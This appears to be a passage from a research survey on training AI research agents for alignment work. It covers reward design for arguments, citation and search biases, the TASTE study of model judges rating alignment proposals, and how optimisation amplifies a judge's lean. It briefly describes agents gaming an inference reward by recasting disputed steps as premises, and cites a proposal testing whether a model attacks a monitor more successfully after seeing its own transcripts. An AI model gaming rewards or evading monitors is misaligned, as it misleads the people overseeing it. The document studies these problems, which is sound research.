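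Disagreement about premises makes an overall verdict hard to use as a reward. Suppose a safety argument has three premises, each accepted by 70% of alignment researchers, and their opinions on the three are independent. Only 34% would accept all three, so most would call the argument unsound even if everyone agreed that its conclusion follows. Training on the average verdict would favour premises that are popular among the graders. *ArgBench* (2026), which tests how models assess arguments, notes that an argument's quality often depends on its audience.

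A better reward would score the inference and the premises separately. The agent would list its premises, and a judge would assess whether someone who accepted all of them should also accept the conclusion as strongly as the agent states it. Researchers who disagree about the premises can often agree on whether the conclusion follows from them. The judge must not supply premises of its own, and the checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has explicit instructions not to. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) has its judge assess whether premises have a proper basis separately from whether each inference is valid. Both use these instructions to evaluate finished outputs, so it is an open question whether they would remain reliable as training rewards.

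When a premise is disputed, the agent could earn reward for accurately reporting who rejects it, why, and what evidence might change their minds. A source-support reward suits part of this task because a judge can check whether the cited researchers hold the views the report attributes to them.

Agents could still game the score for inference by turning the disputed step into a premise. For example, "If these evaluations predict how the next model behaves, and they found no danger, then it will be safe" is much easier to defend than the original conclusion. It is also more honest, because a reader can see what to doubt, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the model is safe. The reward would therefore have to favour arguments whose premises are less disputed than their conclusions, or that reduce a dispute to something an experiment can test. A judge cannot tell from the report alone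 whether an argument does either, since that depends on what researchers already accept and which experiments they could run.

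## Which parts of the alignment literature a research agent finds and cites

A source-support reward can only credit documents the agent found. Deep-research agents mostly read what a search engine or paper database returns, and much alignment research appears in places that scholarly databases often leave out. An agent could therefore cite every source accurately and still miss the strongest objection to its conclusion.

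### Where alignment arguments appear

Alignment researchers publish in journals and conference proceedings, on the preprint server arXiv, on company blogs and personal websites, and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of work on AI and human values, describes uploading papers to arXiv without peer review as widespread.

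The reference list in the paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives a good idea of where alignment research is published. It includes several posts from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, an essay on Carlsmith's website, a post on Redwood Research's blog and a LessWrong post titled "How might we safely pass the buck to AI?" It also includes a forum "shortform" entry, a format that members use for brief notes. Such notes seldom have a journal version, but this paper, which comes from a government institute, cites one. One citation is weak evidence of influence, and nobody seems to have counted how much influential alignment work exists only on forums.

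Some authors prefer posting on forums to publishing formally. One commenter on *publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging more formal publication, had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong and called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". An author who later wants to put a post on arXiv has to reformat it and often expand it, and the moderators may still reject it.

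### Where a forum post can drop out

Suppose an agent is writing a report on evaluation awareness, and a forum post describes a failed attempt to replicate a well-known result on that topic. The agent could miss the post for several reasons.

| Point of loss | What happens |
|---|---|
| Memory | The model has never learned of the post or the terms it uses, so it searches for something else |
| Search index | The database holds papers only |
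| Ranking | The post appears far down the results, and the agent stops reading before it gets there |
| Choice | The agent sees the post but cites a conference paper instead |
| Rubric or scoring rule | The citation earns no credit |
| Training-data filter | The training questions never require a forum post, so the agent gets no practice at finding one |

These losses multiply. If the index holds 80% of the relevant posts, half of those rank high enough for the agent to see, and the agent cites 40% of the ones it sees, the report will cite 16% of the relevant posts. An agent that cited every relevant post it saw would still miss 60%.

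A finished reference list doesn't show at which stage the agent missed or rejected a source. Wheeler (2025), in *Deep research and open access*, sorted the 77 citations in a Gemini report on officer mental health into 49 peer-reviewed papers, 23 open reports and only 5 web pages. Web pages may have ranked low, the agent may have passed them over, or the topic may have had few worth citing. Finding out requires studies that isolate one stage at a time.

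### Recall without a search

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial language models for references on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no search tool, so they had to produce the references from memory. Naser looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. The confirmed references had a median citation count of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields themselves were between 50 and 100.

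This is probably because famous papers appear in many more training documents than obscure ones. All ten models also fabricated references more often when Naser asked for recent work than for foundational work, which fits this explanation.

Naser counted any reference missing from the three databases as fabricated, which probably would have included correctly remembered forum posts. The audit therefore can't show whether models remember LessWrong. When another model searched the web for 75 of the references counted as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real.

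References that at least three models named were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those that only one model named. Keeping only the shared references would remove most fabricated ones, but also any real post that only one model named.

In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, Tay considers invented references a largely solved problem for academic deep-research tools, which search for their sources, but says faithfulness to those sources remains hard. What a model remembers from training may still affect which papers it finds, because it writes its own first query. A model that has read mostly famous papers may not know the name a forum uses for a phenomenon. Naser's audit did not test whether this happens.

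### The index and the ranking

The order of search results can change what an agent concludes even when every relevant document is available. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with fixed collections of documents, each scored from −1 to 1 for how strongly it opposed or supported a claim. Two open-weight models searched for evidence on 200 medical questions twice, once with the supporting studies ranked first and once with the opposing studies first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

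The effect was larger when a publicly available research agent searched documents on 36 debate questions. Reordering the results changed the average score of the first two documents it read by 0.58. In 49% of runs, those two documents fell on a different side (for, against or neutral) from the collection as a whole. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but 64% of pairs were using different queries by the fourth search, so early results evidently affect what the agent looks for next.

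Xiao and colleagues measured the evidence that agents read, not the wording of their reports. But *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al.) found that finished deep-research agents remain highly one-sided on debate questions. In the evaluation-awareness example, an agent that reads three positive papers first may never search for failed replications.

An auditor can partly correct for this by giving more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to pick. When the agent reads one document from a collection of N, the basic estimate of the collection's average score is

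$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{Y-m}{Np}$$

Here Y is the document's score, m is the score a separate model predicted for it in advance, p is the probability that the agent picks it, and $\bar m$ is the average of m over the whole collection.

Suppose two documents support a claim (+1) and two oppose it (−1), so the true average is 0. The agent reads one document, and the ranking gives each supporting document a 40% chance of being read and each opposing document a 10% chance. Using that document's score as the estimate gives 0.6 on average. If all the predictions are 0, the corrected estimate is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 after a supporting document and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 after an opposing one. The agent reads a supporting document 80% of the time and an opposing one 20% of the time, so the corrected estimates average 0, which matches the true average.

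But −2.5 is far outside the scale, so Xiao and colleagues pull estimates from short searches towards the prediction. With the research agent, their method reduced the error by 60% compared with averaging the documents the agent had read, and the predictions alone reduced it by 58%.

Such weighting cannot recover a document that is missing from the index, since the agent can never pick it. An auditor can only give a range for the true average. If a share ρ of the relevant documents is missing and the rest average $\theta_+$, the true average lies between $(1-\rho)\theta_+ - \rho$ and $(1-\rho)\theta_+ + \rho$. Suppose the indexed papers on evaluation awareness average +0.4 and 30% of the relevant documents are forum posts outside the index. The average for the whole literature could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.58, so even its sign would be uncertain. Nobody knows ρ for alignment research,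 and an agent that searches only papers should at least say in its report that it did so.

### The choice among results

A document's source also affects whether an agent selects it from the search results. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 models on live web searches for products, hotels and scholarly work. The agents saw each result's title, web address and a short extract, then chose which results to present. Song and colleagues compared results that met the same requirements, rotating the list so that each result appeared in every position. They gave each source a preference score, which is how many percentage points more likely a model was to select its results than those of an average source.

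| Source in scholarly searches | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (conference papers on language processing) | +30 | +16 to +47 |
| arXiv (preprints) | +26 | +16 to +34 |
| GitHub Pages (project and personal sites) | +11 | +8 to +17 |
| Medium (blog posts) | −16 | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit (forum discussions) | −28 | −38 to −21 |

These models favoured preprints nearly as much as conference papers, so peer review was clearly not a requirement. An alignment argument on arXiv is probably at little disadvantage at this stage. Results for personal sites were mixed. One technical blog scored +21 with one model and −37 with another, while most models showed no clear preference.

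The preference for certain sources often outweighed relevance. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of scholarly results in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the weaker result came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the typical model chose the weaker one about 65% of the time. When the sources were reversed, that figure was about 2%.

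This might reflect real differences between the documents, so Song and colleagues also swapped the web addresses without changing the text. In the scholarly searches, models selected the same text 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had a favoured address. But the agents could not open any pages, and an agent that reads the whole document may rely less on its source.

LessWrong was not among the 20 most common sources in these searches, and no published study appears to have directly measured how research agents treat LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Reddit and Medium are the closest comparisons, but LessWrong posts are often longer and more technical than most posts there. The address swap would be easy to repeat with alignment arguments by showing the same text once as a LessWrong post and once as a preprint.

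An agent's choice of papers would not be neutral even if their source were hidden. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose citations without search or signals of prestige. It used the real titles and abstracts of 120 arXiv papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but invented the author names, shuffled the dates, and hid the venues and citation counts. Each of 11 models wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces, choosing at most 10 papers each time from a random 30.

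The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if papers were chosen at random. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never cited, although each had been offered about 30 times. The models largely cited the same papers most often, even across companies. Even the best combination of models retained about 55% of an average model's excess concentration.

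GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the papers' content, since they barely changed when other models paraphrased all the titles and abstracts without changing their meaning. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. That tendency could help conceptual alignment arguments, but only 11 of the 120 papers were theoretical, and every paper looked like a conventional machine-learning paper.

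It is less clear whether the models were wrong. Eight experts worked on 53 of the same prompts, and their combined choices were indistinguishable from chance. But one person completed 41 of them, so the experiment is weak evidence of what experts in general would prefer.

In trial runs without the limit of ten citations, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable concentration. Allowing an agent a longer reference list may therefore be an easy way to keep less conventional work, at least among documents the agent has already found.

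### What training and scoring can add

All the evidence so far comes from finished models, but Song and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which shows how an accurate reward can create a preference for particular sources. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In each of 5,000 pairs, the better response picked the product that met more of the customer's requirements. Each product was labelled with one of two invented shop names, and in one version 80% of the better products had the same shop's name.

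After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the requirements equally well. The rate was about 50% before training and stayed there when each shop had half of the better products. The labels were correct in every version, so the preference came from the correlation between shop and quality.

A research agent could likewise learn to trust the venue instead of reading the argument if conference papers support the correct answer more often than forum posts do in its training data. Balancing the data would help. Among real shops, all three models Song and colleagues trained initially favoured Amazon, and balanced training brought their choices close to 50%.

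Instructions were less reliable. Telling finished models that a shop's address was unrelated to its prices changed their choices by about 1 point. Adding the missing price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. The equivalent for a research agent would be to read the forum post's methods before choosing, which seems more promising than telling it to ignore the venue.

Scoring rules can exclude forum posts more directly. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests academic research agents using 200 papers from ten disciplines. Each paper had to have become public after 2024 and have at least ten citations. The candidates came from Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, and experts then prioritized quality and landmark work from leading venues. For tasks based on review articles, the answer key is the review's own reference list.

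Guo and colleagues score an agent's sources by matching their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers. LessWrong posts normally have none, so an agent that found a relevant post would probably get no credit for it. The ten-citation minimum also works against arguments that are too new or too unpopular to meet it. This bias would become stronger if developers used citation counts as the reward itself.

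ADRA-Bank is a test, but training can similarly limit the literature an agent encounters. Search-R1 searched only Wikipedia in training, so it could not have found a forum post, and a dispute that happened entirely on LessWrong is unlikely to become one of DeepRubric's training questions. Neither project measured whether these limits made its agent worse at finding forum posts.

### The case for filtering by venue

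A research agent can have good reasons to prefer some sources. In Song and colleagues' scholarly searches, sources whose results met more of the requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.68 among the most common sources, so the models' preferences were partly a reasonable guess about quality. Peer review is also some evidence of soundness, since the researchers in Ho and colleagues' check mostly agreed with the conference reviewers.

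Forum posts vary more in rigour. One reply to *publish or perish* treats rigour as separate from where work appears, and mentions tags that could distinguish long, rigorous work from quick write-ups. Forums also let many people easily repeat a claim, and a filter that removed most of the copies would help with the susceptibility to repeated claims that Yang and colleagues found.

The harm from excluding forum posts depends on which useful documents the search then misses. Suppose a topic has 200 papers, of which 80 are worth reading, and 1,000 forum posts, of which 50 are. Searching only the papers raises the share worth reading from 11% to 40%, but misses 50 of the 130 useful documents. That may be acceptable for a question about drug doses. It is much worse in alignment if the missed posts contain the main objections to the papers.

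As a compromise, an agent can follow the references in documents it has already found. Tay lists this method, called citation chasing, among those behind the recent improvement in search. An agent that started from Bowkis and colleagues' paper could reach the LessWrong post and the shortform entry without reading a thousand others. It would still miss posts that no paper has cited, including any objection the field has so far ignored.

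## How well model judges assess alignment research proposals

After reading the literature, an agent has to choose a project. Training agents to choose well requires a judge that can tell strong proposals from weak ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether finished models can do this. They compared the models' choices between alignment research proposals with those of experienced researchers.

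### Finding labels that researchers agree on

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained with three proposals each, or 135 proposals in all. One proposal is to test whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after it has seen transcripts of its own earlier runs inside that system.

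Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them scored each set of three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in two separate pairs. Baig and colleagues could then check one researcher's preference against the other pair, who had not discussed those proposals with that researcher.

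| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance is 50%, so researchers' first preferences barely predicted what other researchers would prefer. Discussion did not help overall, but it did help when the researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, a result based on only about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the conversation added more than a second opinion would have.

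The transcripts help explain why agreement was so low. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. Researchers can quickly correct a misreading by talking, but they may still expect different results from the same technique even if they have both read the proposal carefully.

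For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

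A judge could in principle score higher than 77%, because the researchers used for checking make mistakes too. Suppose each researcher independently matches the group's underlying view with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Setting A to 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87. A judge that always knew the underlying view would therefore match about 87% of the labels.

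### Nineteen models and 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' rubric and asked them to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the motivating question. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5.

Even 60% is weak evidence of skill on a test this small. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would average 50%, with a standard error of

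$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

Fable 5 is therefore about 1.9 standard errors above chance. It is also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would do as well. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to what guessing would produce. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because many pairs share a proposal.

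Other results suggest Fable 5 has a little real skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model clearly improved in both settings. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it reached 69% when it could see those questions. But this split is the most favourable of several ways to divide a small dataset, and accuracy fell to 61% when the questions were hidden.

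Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when Baig and colleagues asked it to predict a named researcher's preference and 62% when they asked for its own. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier judgments to the rubric raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. With the examples, models often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a researcher usually liked.

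In Ye and Benton's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for alignment experiments, and training raised Haiku 4.5's score by 18 points. On TASTE, however, Opus 4.5 scored 54% and Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, neither distinguishable from guessing. Grading a detailed plan for a fixed project is a different task and may well be easier, but the TASTE results make it harder to assume that human researchers would also judge Haiku's plans to have improved.

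The newest models in the study date from July 2026. No TASTE scores seem to have appeared for later ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which outperformed human experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal. Greater general ability may not be enough to do well on TASTE, since Opus 5 scored near chance despite leading many other tests. A smaller study, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, offers similar evidence. It gave models the main claim of an alignment paper and asked them to propose the experiments that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the stronger Fable 5 on all four papers, although four papers are too few to establish much.

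Opus 5 did much better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests, the largest of which compares models' ratings of philosophical and AI-risk arguments with expert ratings. Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Assessing a written argument may be easier than estimating the value of research nobody has done. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with how that person applied a detailed rubric.

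### Order, prompts and perceived importance

Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, the most of any model. Part of this was ordinary inconsistency, since asking again in the same order changed them by 16 points. Fable 5's probabilities changed by only about 4 points, whether or not the order was reversed. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the benchmark averages over both orders.

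Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question. The rubric told researchers and models to disregard this, because every proposal answered its question well enough. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, a classifier found that 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across five models, or about three pairs per model.

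This error is particularly relevant to deep-research agents, whose rubric rewards mostly measure how well a report answers the given question. Such training might make the error more likely, but testing finished models cannot show whether it did.

The paper's appendix reports a less obvious bias. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and more tractable (easier to complete within the programme). They then correlated these answers with each model's overall preferences and with the researchers' labels.

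| Model's rating of | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly preferred whichever proposal they considered more important, but their importance ratings only weakly predicted which one researchers preferred. Based on squared correlations, Fable 5's importance ratings account for about 56% of the variation in its own preferences but only about 5% in the researchers' preference labels.

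Researchers tended to choose the proposal that models rated as more novel, but the models' own choices were almost unrelated to those ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding from earlier work that model-written paper reviews focused on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews did. The judges in Kanke's rTaste also tended to prefer obvious follow-up experiments.

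A developer might therefore get a better judge by asking separately about novelty and giving the answer more weight. But these correlations come from the same 92 pairs, so the idea needs testing on new proposals. Rewarding novelty heavily could also teach an agent to write proposals that are merely strange.

### How far to trust the labels

All of these comparisons treat the researchers' preferences as correct, but nobody carried out the 135 proposals. If the researchers share a mistaken view of what matters in alignment, a judge that disagrees with them could be right. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels. In the full dataset, that researcher's confident preferences after discussion matched those of other researchers 62% of the time.

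The researchers spent only about six minutes alone on each proposal and another four discussing it. A quick review may reveal little. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two model-written proposals to a real selection meeting for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors that a model had written them. Nobody noticed, and one proposal came last while the other came 37th out of 74.

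The comparison with models was also uneven, because the 77% figure is for researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone and without searching. Models might do better if they could debate the proposals with each other, but Baig and colleagues did not test this.

Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal and also filtered them in several rounds, which probably made the pairs in the test harder to judge. The filtering removed many proposals that a model judge could recognise as weak, so TASTE may understate how well judges would sort an unfiltered batch of ideas, especially one with some obviously poor entries.

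*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a more varied set of computer science proposals. In the study, 105 researchers made over 6,000 blind comparisons of ideas from 14 models and five agent designs. Fourteen model judges matched the researchers' votes on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50.6%. Agreement was lower on feasibility, where the best judge reached 64.6% and only three exceeded 60%.

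Larger differences in quality probably explain much of the higher scores. The weakest systems wrote short overviews with no real method, while the strongest gave equations, algorithms and experimental plans. A judge could often choose correctly by preferring the more complete proposal. When the systems were of similar strength, experts chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time and judges 58.9%. TASTE largely removes this cue by polishing all its proposals the same way into a 200–250-word format.

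Chen and colleagues also report that experts agreed with each other on only 56.8% of comparisons. This figure might suggest that the best judge was better than a human expert, but it is probably too low to serve as a standard for human performance because it is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. By the same formula as before, 56.8% agreement implies that even a perfect judge of the group's view would match only about 68% of individual votes, less than the best judge achieved. The paper's other agreement statistic implies much closer agreement among the experts.

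### Scores before and after the work

Agreement with experts would be stronger evidence that a model judge is accurate if experts could reliably tell which ideas would work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether they can by randomly assigning 43 ideas about prompting language models to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work began and the papers afterwards, without knowing who had written the ideas.

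| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, reviewers significantly preferred the AI ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, the human ideas had higher average scores on all four, though with 43 projects the differences were not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Scores before and after were weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas' excitement scores the correlation was moderately negative.

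Reviewers of the original ideas often assumed the method would work, and they rarely commented on missing baselines, computing requirements or how widely the method would apply. Those weaknesses became visible once there were results. The people running the experiments had made some changes, including replacing planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six AI projects. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

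The reviewers in this study were people, so it does not measure model judges directly, but it does show a problem with the kind of label that TASTE uses. Training an agent on the reviewers' initial preferences, or on the scores of a judge that reproduced them perfectly, would have pushed it towards the AI ideas, whose advantage disappeared once people tested them. Si and colleagues studied a much older model and a narrow kind of project, and the final scores were still reviewers' opinions. However, the reviewers based those opinions on results from testing the ideas, and no one has such results for the TASTE proposals.

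### Signal, noise and lean on contested proposals

A judge's preference between two proposals can reflect their quality (signal), change when the comparison is repeated (noise), or consistently favour a feature that has little to do with quality (lean). Noise tends to average out over thousands of training scores, but lean does not.

Noise seems to be the smallest source of Fable 5's disagreement with the researchers. Its stated probabilities change by only about 4 points between repeats of the same question, yet it disagrees with the researchers on 40% of pairs. Label errors could explain some of this, but by the earlier estimate, a judge that knew the researchers' underlying view would disagree with only about 13% of the labels. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from stable preferences that the researchers do not share, such as the weight Fable 5 gives to perceived importance.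 Noise is a larger part of the problem for less consistent models, such as Qwen3.7-Max, so averaging repeated answers would help them more.

Even if Fable 5's score is not due to chance, it shows only a slight ability to identify the preferred proposal. A judge would score 60% if it identified the preferred proposal in 20% of pairs and chose at random in the rest.

Judging is even harder when researchers disagree about the proposals. In 63 of the 92 pairs, most of the researchers' scores used for checking favoured the proposal originally labelled better, and Fable 5 chose it 64% of the time. In 16 pairs, most of those scores favoured the other proposal. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each agreed with the original label in nine of these 16 pairs (56%), about the same as guessing. Even these pairs had passed the filter for strong confidence and a large score gap. For a typical pair of proposals answering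 the same question, researchers agreed no more often than chance, so there was no shared view for a judge to learn.

Current model judges' scores on contested alignment proposals contain no measurable signal about which side is right. Asking the judge repeatedly or averaging its scores over both presentation orders would make the result more stable, but would not remove its bias toward one side.

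## Whether training against judges would favour fashionable views

If judges share a preference for popular views and methods, training against them might teach alignment agents to write fashionable research that repeats those views and methods. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

- Judges lean towards views that are common in their training text.
- The lean affects which of several answers to the same prompt scores highest.
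- Optimisation turns a small lean into a large change in what the agent writes.
- Nothing later in the process corrects it.

The conclusion needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Familiar prose and familiar views

A judge could plausibly learn to favour fashionable views. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a starting model in which a confident tone and correct answers are correlated. A reward model may then learn to reward the confident tone itself. Popular views could benefit in the same way if most of the well-written arguments in the training text support them.

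A judge could reproduce human preferences perfectly and still favour conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

The evidence on model judges is mixed. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) cite earlier work in which judges rated easily predicted text higher than people did. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, testing each stage as both a writer and a judge of short stories. Training made the stories more predictable but barely changed the judges' preference for predictability. By their best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as 1 percentage point, although the data allow for growth of up to 2.7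 points on an average pair of stories. The judges in only one family slightly preferred predictable stories from the start.

A paper can also defend an unpopular position in ordinary sentences, so predictable prose does not imply a popular view. Studies of research evaluation are more relevant to whether judges favour fashionable views. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open-weight models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. This could reflect real differences in quality. But Gemma 3 27B scored machine-learning research relatively higher than GPT-OSS did, so at least one of the models has a topic bias.

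*LLM-REVal* (2025), which simulated several rounds of research and review, reports that model reviewers overrated papers written by models and undervalued critical work written by people. Undervaluing criticism would be a serious fault in alignment, where an objection is often the most useful contribution. Together, these results make it likely that most judges have some bias, but they provide little evidence on whether that bias depends on how common a view is, which is what the argument requires.

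### When the prompt fixes the topic

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, so a judge's bias affects training only if it changes the scores of some answers to a prompt more than others. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to the score of any plan about interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. If the prompt asks for an interpretability experiment, all eight plans in the group get the extra 0.05, and the bias has no effect on training.

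If the prompt instead asks for the most valuable alignment project, some plans will be about interpretability and others will not, and the 0.05 will favour the interpretability plans every time. Ye and Benton's prompts were safer because each supplied a proposal and asked only for a first experiment. An agent that chooses its own projects, as a full alignment researcher would, works from open-ended prompts.

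Fixing the topic does not remove every lean, because plans on the same topic can still differ in method, assumptions and vocabulary. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges always compared two stories written for the same prompt, so the subtraction would not remove the slight lean in one family, which was about 2.6 percentage points on an average pair.

### How a small preference grows

Many training methods subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The training objective is

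$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) states and proves:

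$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore makes the starting model more likely to give higher-scoring answers. A bonus that every answer receives multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This is why a judge's preference for certain topics has no effect when the prompt fixes the topic.

Suppose a model writes two equally good plans, each half the time, and the judge scores the more fashionable one 0.05 higher. With β = 0.05, the odds in favour of that plan become e^(0.05/0.05), or about 2.7 to 1, so the model ends up writing it 73% of the time. With β = 0.02, the odds are e^2.5, or about 12 to 1, and the model writes it 92% of the time. The table adds two variations.

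| β | Equal quality, fashionable plan starts at 50% | Equal quality, starts at 90% | Fashionable plan 0.03 worse, starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 96% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 99% | 73% |

The last column is the most worrying, since training there moves the model towards the worse plan.

But the formula amplifies differences in quality just as it amplifies the judge's lean. Suppose an unusual plan starts at 10%, its fashionable rival starts at 90%, and the judge still favours the rival by 0.05. To become as likely as its rival, the unusual plan must be better by 0.05 plus β times the logarithm of 9, which is 0.16 when β is 0.05 and 0.09 when β is 0.02. A weaker penalty therefore helps an unusual plan that is much better than its rival, but hurts one that is only as good. The required lead never falls below 0.05, the size of the judge's lean.

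Real training runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, so the percentages describe the endpoint of the pressure, not the result of a run of a given length. GRPO can still make the pressure strong early in training. If four of eight plans score 0.75 and the other four score 0.70, and the lean alone accounts for the difference, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.025 gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for four right and four wrong answers. Where the plans also differ in quality, the standard deviation is larger and the lean has less influence.

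Strengthening the penalty counteracts the pressure but doesn't remove it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces that pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. Without a penalty, the resulting policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The plans scoring 0.75 and 0.70 would then be produced about 52% and 48% of the time, but a plan that deserved to win clearly would also gain little advantage.

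### Making popularity the reward

So far the lean toward fashionable views has been accidental, but *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the community's response the training target. Its method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, trains a judge to predict how a field received a piece of work, then trains a second model to score highly with that judge.

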